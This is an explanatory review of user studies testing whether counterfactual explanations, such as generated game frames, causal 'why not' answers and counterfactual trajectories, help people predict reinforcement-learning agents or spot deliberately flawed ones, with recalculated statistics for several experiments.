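# User studies of counterfactual explanations for agent behavior

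## What a counterfactual explanation of an agent is, and how its usefulness is tested

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an event by describing what would have happened if some detail had been different. For an artificial agent, it describes either a slightly different situation in which the agent would have acted differently, or what would have happened if the agent had taken another action. Since at least 2019, researchers have tested whether people understand an agent better after seeing such explanations. They have asked participants to predict the agent's next move, identify the defective agent in a pair, name a strategy or say why a task failed. Most of the experiments are small, typically with a few dozen people per group. Participants usually have no training in machine learning, and the agents usually play simple video games.

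### A robot that takes a detour

A warehouse robot carrying boxes leaves the straight aisle to drive around a worker. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to introduce counterfactual explanations. It suggests that a person who had to explain the detour would probably say that the robot would have driven straight to its target if the worker had not been in the way.

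The robot is an agent, meaning that it repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. These agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose the robot earns a point for each delivery and loses ten for touching a person. After enough attempts, it will steer around people even though nobody programmed it to. The policy is then a neural network, a large collection of learned numbers, and a warehouse manager cannot tell from those numbers why the robot took a detour.

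Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts how the agent's situation will change after an action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) write the model's estimate as Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the action. The robot can then do part of its practice using these predictions, which saves slow driving in the real warehouse. A sequence of future states that the model predicts while the robot stands still is called an imagined rollout. DreamerV3, the world-model agent that Singh and colleagues adapted, predicts latent states instead of camera pictures. To form a latent state, an encoder compresses each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, and the model joins that list to a summary of what came before. A decoder can turn the latent state back into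 a picture for a person to look at.

### Four answers to the same question

Someone who watched the detour and had expected a straight run could get several quite different answers.

One is a picture of the same aisle without the worker, with a caption saying that here the robot drives straight. This is a counterfactual state, a slightly changed version of the situation that is meant to make the agent choose a different action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea for agents that play Atari video games. In one of its examples, an enemy disappears from the screen, and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting.

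A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the same situation. If the robot had driven on while the worker stood in the aisle, for example, it might have stopped a metre short and waited. An engineer can give a world model the actual state and the alternative action, and the model predicts the next state. This prediction may be wrong. *Look Back* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with counterfactual world models, names model errors as a limit on the use of imagined experience, and a robot that has never driven towards a worker has little experience from which to predict the result.

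Engineers can also give the model a list of alternative actions and apply each one to the state the model has just predicted. This produces a counterfactual trajectory, such as going straight, braking, waiting, driving on and arriving. Because each prediction starts from the previous one, errors can build up. Singh and colleagues describe these trajectories but doubt that they give confused users the information they lack, since someone who wanted the robot to go straight already knows roughly where that leads. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order to predict what the state should have been before the desired action, and showed participants that state.

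The remaining form is an answer in words to a "why not" question. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, generated such answers for an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. They used a causal model, which is a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with an equation for each influence. People draw the diagram in advance, and the equations are learned from the agent's experience during training. To answer "Why not build barracks?" when the agent built a supply depot, the method traces the chain of effects from each action and keeps only the differences. In the worked example, the agent has one supply depot and the best number according to the model is three. The answer is that building a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more of them to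 reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. For the robot, the answer might be "Turning keeps more distance from the worker, and the goal is delivery without collisions." This gives the manager a reason for the turn, but not what would have to change for the robot to go straight.

### The formal definition

Counterfactual states have the tidiest definition. Write s for the state and π for the policy, so that π(s) = a is the action the agent takes, and pick some other action a′. The task is to find

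the state s′ with the smallest distance d(s, s′) for which π(s′) = a′.

For the robot, s is the aisle with the worker, a is turning left, a′ is going straight, and s′ is the same aisle without the worker. If the change didn't have to be small, a picture of an empty car park would also count as an explanation, since the robot presumably goes straight there too. The manager would then learn nothing about how the worker affected the robot's choice.

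This recipe goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who were writing about automated decisions such as loan refusals. Their applicant earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find the changed input x′, they minimize

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalizes missing that output and the second penalizes moving far from the original x. The weight λ sets the trade-off, and the procedure raises it step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

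The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades. With an ordinary squared distance, one counterfactual changed a student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6. Scaling each change by how much that quantity normally varies kept the values in a sensible range. They recommend summing absolute changes, scaled in a similar way, because this tends to alter only a few quantities. Camera images have no equally obvious distance. For example, erasing a worker can produce a larger total pixel change than slightly dimming the whole scene.

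Explaining agents raises difficulties that explaining loan decisions does not. Jasmina Gajcin's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2022) describes two. First, a state that closely resembles the current one may be unreachable from it. Two chess positions, for example, can look almost identical although no legal sequence of moves leads from one to the other. Second, the cause of an action may lie outside the state. If the robot took the detour because its training weighted safety above speed, no change to the state of the aisle will reveal that reason.

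### Changing the picture or changing the latent state

An engineer can make the change at the input, by editing the picture and running the policy on the result. In principle, anyone can then see what changed, but neural networks can react to edits that people barely perceive. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for the smallest change is essentially the technique other researchers use to fool image classifiers. Applied literally to the robot's camera images, this search could produce two pictures that look the same to the manager but make the robot act differently. The pair would satisfy the formal definition without helping the manager understand the robot's behavior.

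Olson and colleagues work on the latent state instead. They split the agent's network into a part that turns a game frame into 256 numbers, z, and a part that turns z into a probability for each action. They re-encode z in a more compact form, search nearby for a point at which the other action becomes likely, and have a separate generator network draw a matching frame. Nobody can read the change in the numbers directly, so participants depend on the drawing, which can be wrong. In the submarine game Seaquest, one generated frame showed the player's submarine in two places at once. Agents like DreamerV3 are harder to explain this way because their latent state includes a summary of the past, so a change to it could mean a different history behind the same camera picture.

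Because a learned generator produces the pictures, the agent might not take the stated action, a′, in them. Researchers check this by feeding the generated states back to the agent and measuring validity, the share of states in which it picks a′. Huber and colleagues report values from 0.46 to 0.70 for their own method, depending on the agent, so 30% to 54% of captions such as "here the agent would go straight" would be false. The check is also approximate, because their agents detect movement from the last four frames, but the method generates only one. The researchers copied that frame four times, so nothing in the test scene moves.

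### Why researchers expected these explanations to suit people

Much of the optimism comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveys over 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, on how people explain things to one another. A central finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why P happened generally mean why P happened rather than Q. P is the fact (the detour), and Q, the outcome they had expected, is the foil (the straight run). Miller reserves the word "counterfactual" for the hypothetical case in which the cause is missing, which here means the aisle without the worker. Work on agents uses the word more loosely, for both the alternative action and the altered state.

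What counts as a good answer depends on the foil. "There was a worker in the aisle" is a good answer for a manager who expected the robot to go straight, but not for one who expected it to pass on the right, because a worker in the aisle would explain a turn to either side. Once the foil is clear, the answer can be short because it only needs to cover the difference between what happened and the foil. Miller concludes that lay people will probably find contrastive explanations more intuitive than complete ones. He also cites an eye-tracking experiment on colliding balls by Gerstenberg and colleagues. When participants judged what would have happened without the collision, their eyes followed the path the ball would have taken.

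Wachter and colleagues also make the practical argument that the recipient of a counterfactual explanation doesn't need to know the model's internal logic. Even the small neural network they trained on law-school data had 941 weights.

These are reasons to run the experiments, but they don't establish what the results will be. In conversation, the listener supplies the foil (the alternative to be explained against), or the speaker guesses it. In the game studies, software often picks it. Huber and colleagues used a reversal in corridors and a random new direction at intersections, which may not be what any participant was wondering about. Madumal and colleagues let participants choose the question, which is closer to what Miller describes.

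### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Performance measures score participants' answers as right or wrong, while self-report ratings record their own judgments of satisfaction, trust, confidence or effort. Madumal and colleagues collected both. Participants watched eight short clips and chose what the agent would do next, and they separately rated the explanations and their trust in the agent on five-point scales. People can feel that they understand an agent and still predict it badly, so only the prediction score is direct evidence of understanding. Ratings help answer other questions, such as whether people would tolerate the explanations in daily use.

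More trust in an agent is not always better. Calibrated trust means relying on an agent for the tasks it does well and not for those it does badly. If a robot works well around people but handles glassware badly, a manager with calibrated trust would let it work around people but keep it away from glassware. Huber and colleagues tested calibration through choices. Participants saw pairs of agents that play the maze game Pacman and picked one to play on their behalf, once to score more points and once to survive longer. The researchers determined the correct choices from 50 recorded games per agent.

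A score needs a baseline for comparison, such as chance level, which is the score that guessing would produce. In the DreamerV3 experiment, participants named the cause of a failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a guesser would be right one time in 16. Scoring rules can also change the baseline. Madumal and colleagues gave two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so a participant who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

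But people can beat chance without the explanation under test, because they have common sense and a video of the robot swerving around a worker already tells them a lot. Studies therefore use a control group that does the same task without that explanation. In the study by Singh and colleagues, both groups saw the video and four snapshots from it, but only one also saw the generated pictures. A difference between the groups reflects the effect of the added pictures as a whole, and some of it could come from having more to look at. Madumal and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding a group that received a simpler, non-causal explanation.

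These are between-participants comparisons, in which each group of people sees a different condition. Small groups can differ by chance. Huber and colleagues calculated in advance that 28 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected. After exclusions, the groups had 30, 28 and 23 people, and women made up 40% of the control group but 26% of the group with the new explanations. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanation had no effect, and call the result significant when it falls below 0.05. With groups this small, a study could easily miss a modest real effect. A within-participants comparison tests the same people under both conditions, which removes differences between people but lets practice and fatigue in the first condition affect results in the second.

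An experiment without a no-explanation condition can rank explanations but can't show whether any of them helps. Suppose 70% of the people who see one kind of picture correctly say why a robot turned, against 55% for another kind. If 75% would have answered correctly from the video alone, both kinds of picture made people less accurate, but the two scores wouldn't show this. Olson and colleagues had no separate no-explanation group in their Space Invaders experiment. Each participant judged the agents once after watching videos and again after seeing explanations, which gave each person their own baseline. But by the second judgment, participants had also spent more time on the task and seen a chart summarizing their own answers. A group that judged twice with no explanation in between would have shown how much people improve just from a second try.

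## Experiments in which people look for a flawed agent

Finding a planted flaw is a good test of an explanation because the experimenters know the right answer. In the best-known study of this kind, by Olson and colleagues, 60 people compared two agents that played Space Invaders, one of which could not see its own ship. Among participants who saw generated counterfactual states, the share who identified the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) still cites that rise. The main result is more reliable than some of the statistics reported with it, but it probably depends heavily on the choice of flaw.

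### How the method draws a changed frame

In Space Invaders, a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching enemies and takes cover under three barriers. The method starts with a trained agent and a large record of its games, which includes the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions in each frame. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) first described the design, which adds four components to the agent. The sizes below come from that version.

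The encoder compresses a frame into 16 numbers. The discriminator learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, while the encoder learns to prevent that prediction. This training pushes the encoder to drop information that reveals the agent's choice and keep the rest of the scene.

The generator learns to redraw the original frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The 16 numbers no longer hold the details that bear on the agent's choice, so the generator has to get those details from the probabilities. For instance, if the agent usually fires when an enemy is overhead, the generator learns to draw an enemy there when the probability of firing is high. A weight called λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the discriminator. If λ is too low, the generator can redraw the frame without using the probabilities, so changing them barely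 alters the picture. If λ is too high, the frames stop looking like the game.

The remaining component, a Wasserstein auto-encoder, learns to compress the agent's latent state z from 256 numbers to 128 and to restore it. Many combinations of the 256 numbers match no situation in the game, so a search among them can easily end on a meaningless one. The auto-encoder arranges the compressed states so that similar situations stay close together, with fewer gaps between them.

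To explain a frame s, the method looks for a compressed state z_w that minimizes

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)).

A(s) is the agent's latent state for the frame, E_w compresses it, D_w restores it, and π gives the probability of the alternative action a′. The first term keeps the search near the actual situation, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely.

Suppose the agent moves right and the user asks about shooting. The search starts from the compressed state of the actual frame and changes its 128 numbers a little at a time. It might end at a state where shooting has a probability of 60% instead of 10%. The generator then combines the new probabilities with the 16 numbers from the original frame and draws the counterfactual state. The agent rarely gives an action a probability of 100%, so setting shooting to 100% without a search, though simpler, could make the generator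 draw an unrealistic picture.

The generator is trained only to imitate real frames, so it isn't penalized when its finished picture wouldn't make the agent shoot. Huber and colleagues point out this limitation, and in their later tests the pictures rarely changed the agent's action.

### Why the researchers wanted a task with a right answer

In the 2019 experiment, 30 people with no expertise in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated the realism of 30 images from 1 to 6. Real game frames averaged 4.97 and generated counterfactual states averaged 4.00. Frames from a stripped-down version of the method, without the encoder, the discriminator or the auto-encoder, averaged 1.93. Olson and colleagues found no significant difference between the generated and real frames (p = 0.458). This is weak evidence that the two look alike, because their average ratings differed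 by almost a full point on a six-point scale.

The same participants then watched the agent play, went through a guided tutorial and studied ten counterfactual states. The tutorial was included because many of them found counterfactuals confusing. Each counterfactual state appeared beside the original frame and an image highlighting the changes. Software chose the frames with a rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spread its probability over the actions. For each frame, it chose the alternative action that required the largest shift in the compressed latent state. Participants therefore saw fairly large changes, even though the method looks for the smallest change that leads to any given action.

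When participants rated their own understanding before and after the explanations, 15 ratings rose, 8 fell and 7 stayed the same. The reported p-value of 0.098 is from a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. The researchers acknowledged that they would have preferred an objective measure. They considered asking people to predict the agent's next action, but Anderson and colleagues had found that prediction is difficult because an agent's choices can be counterintuitive. Looking for flaws avoids that problem, since a participant can recognize a flawed agent without being able to predict its actions.

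### The agent that could not see its ship

For the 2021 experiment, Olson and colleagues trained a normal agent and a flawed one. They masked the pixels showing the ship's position in the flawed agent's input but left the rest of the game visible. The two agents still earned nearly equal scores, so a developer who compared only the scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

Each participant first watched videos of both agents and said which one was flawed, with "can't tell" as an option. Half of the participants then studied generated counterfactual states, while the rest studied nearest-neighbor explanations, which are real frames from the recorded games. For each situation, the software found a similar frame in which the agent had taken the alternative action. These frames are realistic, but they come from other moments of play, so they can differ from the original situation in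 many ways at once.

Participants answered questions about the explanations and saw a chart that summarized their answers. They then judged the agents a second time and said what they thought the flaw was. Someone guessing at random would have named the right flaw 12.5% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct agent, before | Correct agent, after | Named the exact flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual states | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
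| Nearest-neighbor game frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

The last column matters because a person can pick the defective agent by luck or for a poor reason. Of the 27 people who ended up choosing the right agent after seeing generated states, at least nine could not say what was wrong with it. In the nearest-neighbor group, five people named the flaw, close to the three or four expected from guessing.

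### Recalculating the statistics

The printed statistics are less clear-cut than the counts. The recalculated p-values in this subsection were calculated for this report and are two-sided unless noted.

Olson and colleagues write in one place that the nearest-neighbor explanations helped significantly, but their own counts show that correct answers fell from 19 to 14. The confusion probably comes from their statistical test, which can give a significant result for a change in any direction. Their p-values for the change from before to after are 0.0011 for generated states and 0.0009 for nearest neighbors. Both match a goodness-of-fit test that takes the "before" counts as the expected values and measures how far the "after" counts depart from them. In the nearest-neighbor group, "can't tell" answers rose from 2 to 7, which accounts for 12.5 of the 13.8 points in the test statistic. The number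 of people who chose the wrong agent stayed at nine. The real frames seem to have left people less sure, without making more of them choose wrongly.

The test also treats the first-round judgments as exact, although they came from only 30 people and would have varied with a different 30. An ordinary chi-squared test, which accounts for chance variation in both rounds, gives p-values of about 0.01 for generated states and about 0.17 for nearest neighbors. The paper also contains a p-value of about 10⁻⁹, which cannot come from an ordinary test on the before-and-after table. A one-sided comparison of 18 correct flaw descriptions with the guessing rate of 12.5% does produce a value of that size.

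An ordinary chi-squared test isn't quite right either, because it assumes that the two rounds involve different people. Here the same 30 people answered twice. The suitable method is McNemar's test, which counts only those who switched between a correct and an incorrect answer. The totals don't reveal how many switched in each direction, but they do set limits:

- **Generated states.** Ten more people were right afterwards. If nobody went from right to wrong, p is about 0.002. If three people did, the most that the totals allow, it is about 0.02. The improvement is significant in every case.
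- **Nearest neighbors.** Five fewer people were right afterwards. The p-value lies between about 0.06 and 0.44, so these data don't show that real frames made people worse, and they give no sign of a benefit.

The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because the groups contain different people and no assumptions are needed about who switched. After the explanations, 27 of 30 people chose correctly in one group and 14 of 30 in the other. A chi-squared test gives p of about 0.0003. Fisher's exact test, which avoids an approximation that can fail with small counts, gives about 0.0006. The nearest-neighbor group had started slightly ahead, so a weaker start doesn't explain its lower score. In one group 18 people named the flaw, compared with 5 in the other, and Fisher's test gives p of about 0.001 for that difference.

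People who saw generated states did better than people who saw real frames, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there was no group without explanations. A second try alone probably doesn't account for ten extra correct answers, since the nearest-neighbor group also had a second try and didn't improve. But if the real frames were confusing, they could have cancelled out a benefit from practice in that group.

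### Why this flaw suited the method

Huber and colleagues explain that this task was favorable because participants could find the flaw if the ship never changed in the flawed agent's counterfactual states while other objects often did. Participants only had to notice in the pictures that enemies vanished and shots moved but the ship always stayed in place. The ship also stayed in place when Huber and colleagues tested the flawed agent again.

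This is expected from the generator's design. The encoder drops the details that help the discriminator guess the agent's action. A blind agent doesn't use the ship's position to choose its action, so training does little to make the encoder drop it. The position therefore passes through the 16 numbers into the new picture, whatever action the user asks about. The normal agent does use the position, so the encoder drops it, and the generator has to infer it from the action probabilities and may draw the ship somewhere else.

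It also means that the pictures could help even if the agent would not take the action stated in the caption in the new frame, because participants just needed to see which objects moved and which did not.

The nearest-neighbor frames lack this clue. In a real frame from another moment, the ship has usually moved, whether or not the agent can see it. A participant who assumed that the agent used everything that differed between the frames would conclude that the flawed agent took its ship's position into account. This may be why so few people in that group named the flaw. It also means that nearest neighbors are a rather weak comparison for this defect, and the difference between the groups might be smaller for a defect that both kinds of picture could reveal.

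Participants saw the counterfactual states with highlights and a chart. The highlights marked what had changed, so participants didn't have to search for small differences between two frames. The chart added up each person's answers over the whole series, which helped them keep track of whether an object ever changed. No group saw the counterfactual states without these aids, so the experiment measures only the combined effect of the pictures, highlights and chart. People who saw the pictures one at a time without the aids, as they might in a real monitoring tool, could do considerably worse.

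A smaller concern is that Olson and colleagues set λ to 100 for the flawed agent but to about 50 for most of their agents. A higher λ makes the generator depend more heavily on the action probabilities. If the normal agent had the usual setting, some of the visible contrast between the two sets of pictures may have come from the generators rather than the agents.

Huber and colleagues also argue that harder tasks require people to learn how an object must change to alter the agent's action, as well as which objects matter. An agent that avoids ghosts and an agent that chases them both react when a ghost moves, so someone who notes only that the ghost matters can't tell them apart.

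### Watching the agent start from unfamiliar places

A masked ship affects every moment of play, but other weaknesses appear only when the agent reaches a situation it never encountered in training, so videos of its usual behavior won't reveal them. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to show people these situations in advance.

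Their method uses videos of the agent rather than generated images. The trained agent starts to act in its normal environment, and the software pauses it at a random point. A separate exploration policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps and steers the agent somewhere it would not normally go. The trained agent resumes control from there, and participants watch a video of what it does. The researchers call the new starting points counterfactual states because the video shows what the agent would do if it had ended up there. They use the term more loosely than the work on Space Invaders does, because the agent doesn't have to choose a different action. An advantage of this method is that every situation in the videos can occur, at least in the training environment, because the agent reached it through legal moves.

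The test environment was a small grid of four connected rooms with a goal to reach. The researchers hand-coded the exploration policy to choose any reachable square with equal probability and walk there. They did this to test whether varied examples help people at all, without also testing whether a learned policy could find such examples. A learned policy in a complicated environment would probably cover the possibilities less evenly.

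The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw ten videos and answered ten questions. One group saw random recordings of the agent from its usual starting area. Another saw recordings with "critical" moments, when the agent strongly preferred one action. The third group saw the agent continue from the unfamiliar places.

In one task, the agent had learned to start in the top-left room and usually failed from the room used in the test. Participants saw the beginning of a test run and chose among three videos of what happened next. One video showed the real agent. The other two showed agents that the researchers had designed to behave differently, one of which always reached the goal. In the other task, participants predicted only whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given starting point, which could be in any of the four rooms.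 This task used two agents, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and another only from the bottom-right.

| Videos shown | Chose the real continuation (guessing: 33%) | Predicted success or failure (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random recordings | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical moments | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Unfamiliar starts | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

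Frost and colleagues report a significant advantage for the unfamiliar starts when people chose the continuation, and no significant difference when they predicted success. But with ten people answering ten questions each, the 36% scored by the group shown unfamiliar starts is well within the range that guessing would produce (author's arithmetic). The method stands out because the other two groups did far worse than guessing. They had seen the agent only in its home room, where it usually succeeds, and many of them presumably picked the video in which it succeeded again. The researchers noticed that some participants believed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Seeing the agent fail elsewhere seems to have corrected this mistake, but it didn't teach people to recognize how this agent fails.

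The design of the other task may explain why the advantage shrank there. Recordings from the top-left room show mostly success for one agent and mostly failure for the other. Someone who expects the same result in every room will be wrong about three of the four rooms with the first agent, but right about three of the four with the second. That habit greatly lowered scores on continuations, but here it helped with the second agent. A participant who always answered "fail" would have scored 75% if the questions were spread evenly over the rooms (author's arithmetic), which is higher than any group's average.

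Frost and colleagues attribute some of the poor performance to the participants, who probably had little experience with reinforcement learning and little time to study the agent. They suggest trying the method with developers. They also expect the method to fail if the agent starts in a place it could never have reached in training, because the exploration policy cannot take it there beforehand, or if the rules of movement change everywhere, because recordings made under the old rules will be misleading. Neither case appeared in the experiment, which changed only the starting position.

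### Flaws that need a trigger, and comparisons across many flaws

Some faults appear only after a particular event. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, built driving agents that switched policies when a trigger occurred. One agent began to favor the top lane, and another tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning had to pick the trigger from four options and describe how the behavior changed.

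Eight participants used ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people ask for recordings of particular kinds of behavior. The other five watched HIGHLIGHTS, an automatic selection of the agent's most important moments. According to Rachum and colleagues, the HIGHLIGHTS group had more correct ideas at the start, and the ASQ-IT group did better only after participants had gone back and checked their ideas. Neither tool generates counterfactual states, and groups of eight and five are too small for a firm comparison. Still, the study shows people testing their suspicions about an agent, which the Space Invaders experiment left out. Participants in the Space Invaders experiment could form a suspicion about the ship, but they saw a prepared set of pictures and could not request the one that would have tested it.

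Each of these experiments used one flaw or a couple of them, and each compared its preferred method with only one or two alternatives. Rachum and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies they review compared several explanation methods on a controlled set of faults. They propose a benchmark to do that, though as of August 2026 they had published only the design. A language model that writes code would take the place of the human developer. It would receive a broken agent and one explanation method, use the method as often as it liked within a budget, and try to repair the agent. The score is

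(performance after repair − broken performance) / (healthy performance − broken performance),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A method gets credit only for what it adds to the score of the same language model working without any explanation.

The proposed faults are very different from a hidden ship. In one, an agent that collects treasure gives too little weight to distant rewards because its discount factor, which sets the value of later rewards, is 0.3 instead of 0.99. In another, a temperature sensor in a data center reads 5°C too high. No object stays frozen in a counterfactual picture of the treasure agent, so a person would have to compare several pictures and notice how near the large treasure must be before the agent goes for it.

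Rachum and colleagues also predict that, for at least one fault, some explanation method will leave the repairer worse off than having no explanation. They expect this to happen when an explanation draws attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. The fall from 19 correct answers to 14 among people who saw real Space Invaders frames fits that prediction, although a drop of five could easily be chance.

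## Experiments in which people predict an agent's next action

People could find the flawed Space Invaders agent by noticing which object never moved, even if they couldn't predict the agent's next action. To test whether people can predict it, researchers show them a new situation without an explanation and ask what the agent will do next. Seeing explanations beforehand has raised scores in some experiments, but the gains were mostly modest and depended on the situations and questions the researchers chose.

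### What a correct prediction shows

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) write in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that a good mental model lets a person understand a system's behavior and a very good one lets them predict it. For example, a manager who knows only that a warehouse robot avoids workers can give a plausible explanation for a detour after watching it. To predict the detour, the manager must also know how close a worker has to be, which side the robot usually takes and when it waits instead.

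But prediction scores can also mislead. Almost anyone will predict that the robot drives straight down an empty aisle, so a correct answer there is weak evidence that the explanation helped. People can also answer correctly by using a crude rule of thumb that sometimes gives the same answer as the agent's policy. And someone who understands most of the policy could still make a wrong prediction when the agent succeeds in a way that people find strange, such as pausing at an empty junction because workers often step out there.

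### Causal answers in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft II study included a group that received no explanations, so it can show whether explanations improved prediction at all. Their causal diagram, called an action influence model, covers nine quantities and four actions, and each arrow is associated with an action. For example, the number of barracks affects the size of the army only through the action of training marines.

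The software learns the equations during training. It stores the state, action, reward and next state at each step, then fits a regression equation for each effect using random batches of these records. A record in which the agent built a supply depot updates only the equation for the number of depots, the only one associated with that action.

To answer a "why" question, the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the first quantity in the chain, the quantities just before the reward, and the reward itself, and omits anything in between. A "why not" question requires two chains. If the user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, one chain runs from depots to army units to destroyed enemy units and buildings, and the other runs from barracks to army units to the same goals. The software then uses the equations to work out the conditions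 under which barracks would be the better choice. These conditions differ from the present state only in the number of depots, so only the depots enter the answer. The answer includes the need for more depots but omits the best number, three, which would help someone predict when the agent will stop building them.

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Mechanical Turk and split them into four equal groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent. One group saw only the clips. Another also received "relevant variable" explanations, which state that an action is likely to increase a certain quantity. The other two received causal answers, one in the form above and the other in a more detailed version that broke actions into smaller steps. People in these groups could ask several questions about each clip, and they saw part of the diagram next to each answer.

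Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. Four could be solved with a causal chain from the earlier clips, but with different numbers. The other four required combining chains, and participants scored slightly lower on these.

| Explanation | Average points out of 16 | Average correct out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.1 |
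| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

The last column comes from the researchers' second analysis, which gave "I don't know" no marks instead of half marks (author's arithmetic). The averages barely changed, so participants seldom chose that answer and the half marks had little effect on the result.

The group with causal answers scored about 2.4 points more than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and about 2 points more than the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). The relevant-variable group also saw a diagram, so having a diagram probably doesn't explain the higher score. The gain over no explanation equals slightly more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Its confidence interval runs from about a quarter of a prediction to two predictions, so the true effect could be very small or quite useful.

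More information did not clearly improve participants' predictions. Those who received detailed causal answers did not score significantly higher than those who received no explanation (p = 0.097), and people who asked more questions did not score higher. How much the participants without explanations understood is also unclear. They chose from three options, and the paper does not specify whether "I don't know" was one of them. If it was, someone guessing between the other two would average four correct answers, nearly the same as this group.

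### Adding the action that comes later

For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers collected 240 explanations of a StarCraft II agent, which 30 people gave in their own words. Participants mentioned actions and quantities most often, then things the agent would do later. One wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In the paper's example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident the next day.

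The new explanations therefore name a distal action, the later action that depends most on the current one. A recurrent neural network, which processes events in sequence, predicts this action from the agent's recent states and actions.

The researchers also began taking the reasons from a decision tree, a short series of threshold questions, which they trained to imitate the agent's choices. Their earlier equations, which describe the game, can show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. Suppose the agent has three barracks, and the tree's path to its action includes the question "More than two barracks?" To find a counterfactual, the software lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just across the threshold, and checks whether the tree now selects the other action.

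In one example, the older explanation for training a marine is that it gives the agent more army units. The distal version adds that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training a marine enables an attack. Because it adds both a threshold and a future action, a better score wouldn't show which addition helped.

Ninety people worked through three custom scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person received no explanation in one scenario, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. Thirty people therefore saw each combination of scenario and explanation condition, and each gave four answers per scenario. Participants chose among three actions and "I don't know", so guessing among the actions would be right a third of the time.

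| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper also gives 50% for the causal group in the fighting scenario, but its test statistics match 53% (author's arithmetic).

Participants did better with distal explanations than with no explanation in all three scenarios. They did significantly better with distal than with causal explanations only in the building scenario, where the researchers had changed the question from "What will the agent do next?" to "What would you do next?" Participants in that scenario were choosing their own move to help the agent, and an explanation of which action enables which other action nearly gives them the answer. In the two scenarios that asked participants to predict the agent's action, they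 scored 7 and 9 percentage points higher with distal than with causal explanations, but neither difference was significant.

The follow-up also weakens the case for the original causal explanations. Participants who received them scored higher on average than those who received no explanation in every scenario, but the statistical significance of the clearest advantage, in the fighting scenario, depends on the test. The difference is significant when the researchers treat all 120 answers in each group as independent (p = 0.019), but narrowly misses significance in their t-test on participants' scores (p = 0.056). Participants' scores are the more appropriate unit because each person gave four answers.

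### Counterfactual states that the agent can reach

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) showed participants a picture of a changed situation, which neither StarCraft II study did. Gajcin and Dusparic designed the method to avoid situations that look similar to the current one but that the agent could never reach. The software searches from the current state for a short series of actions that leads to a state in which the agent would choose the alternative action, a′.

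The search builds a tree. Its root is the current state x, and each branch is an action. In every round, the software follows the branches to a promising state, tries all possible actions from there in a simulator and scores the results. It then updates the scores of the branches that led there. To choose a branch at state n, it looks for the action a with the highest value of

Q(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a)).

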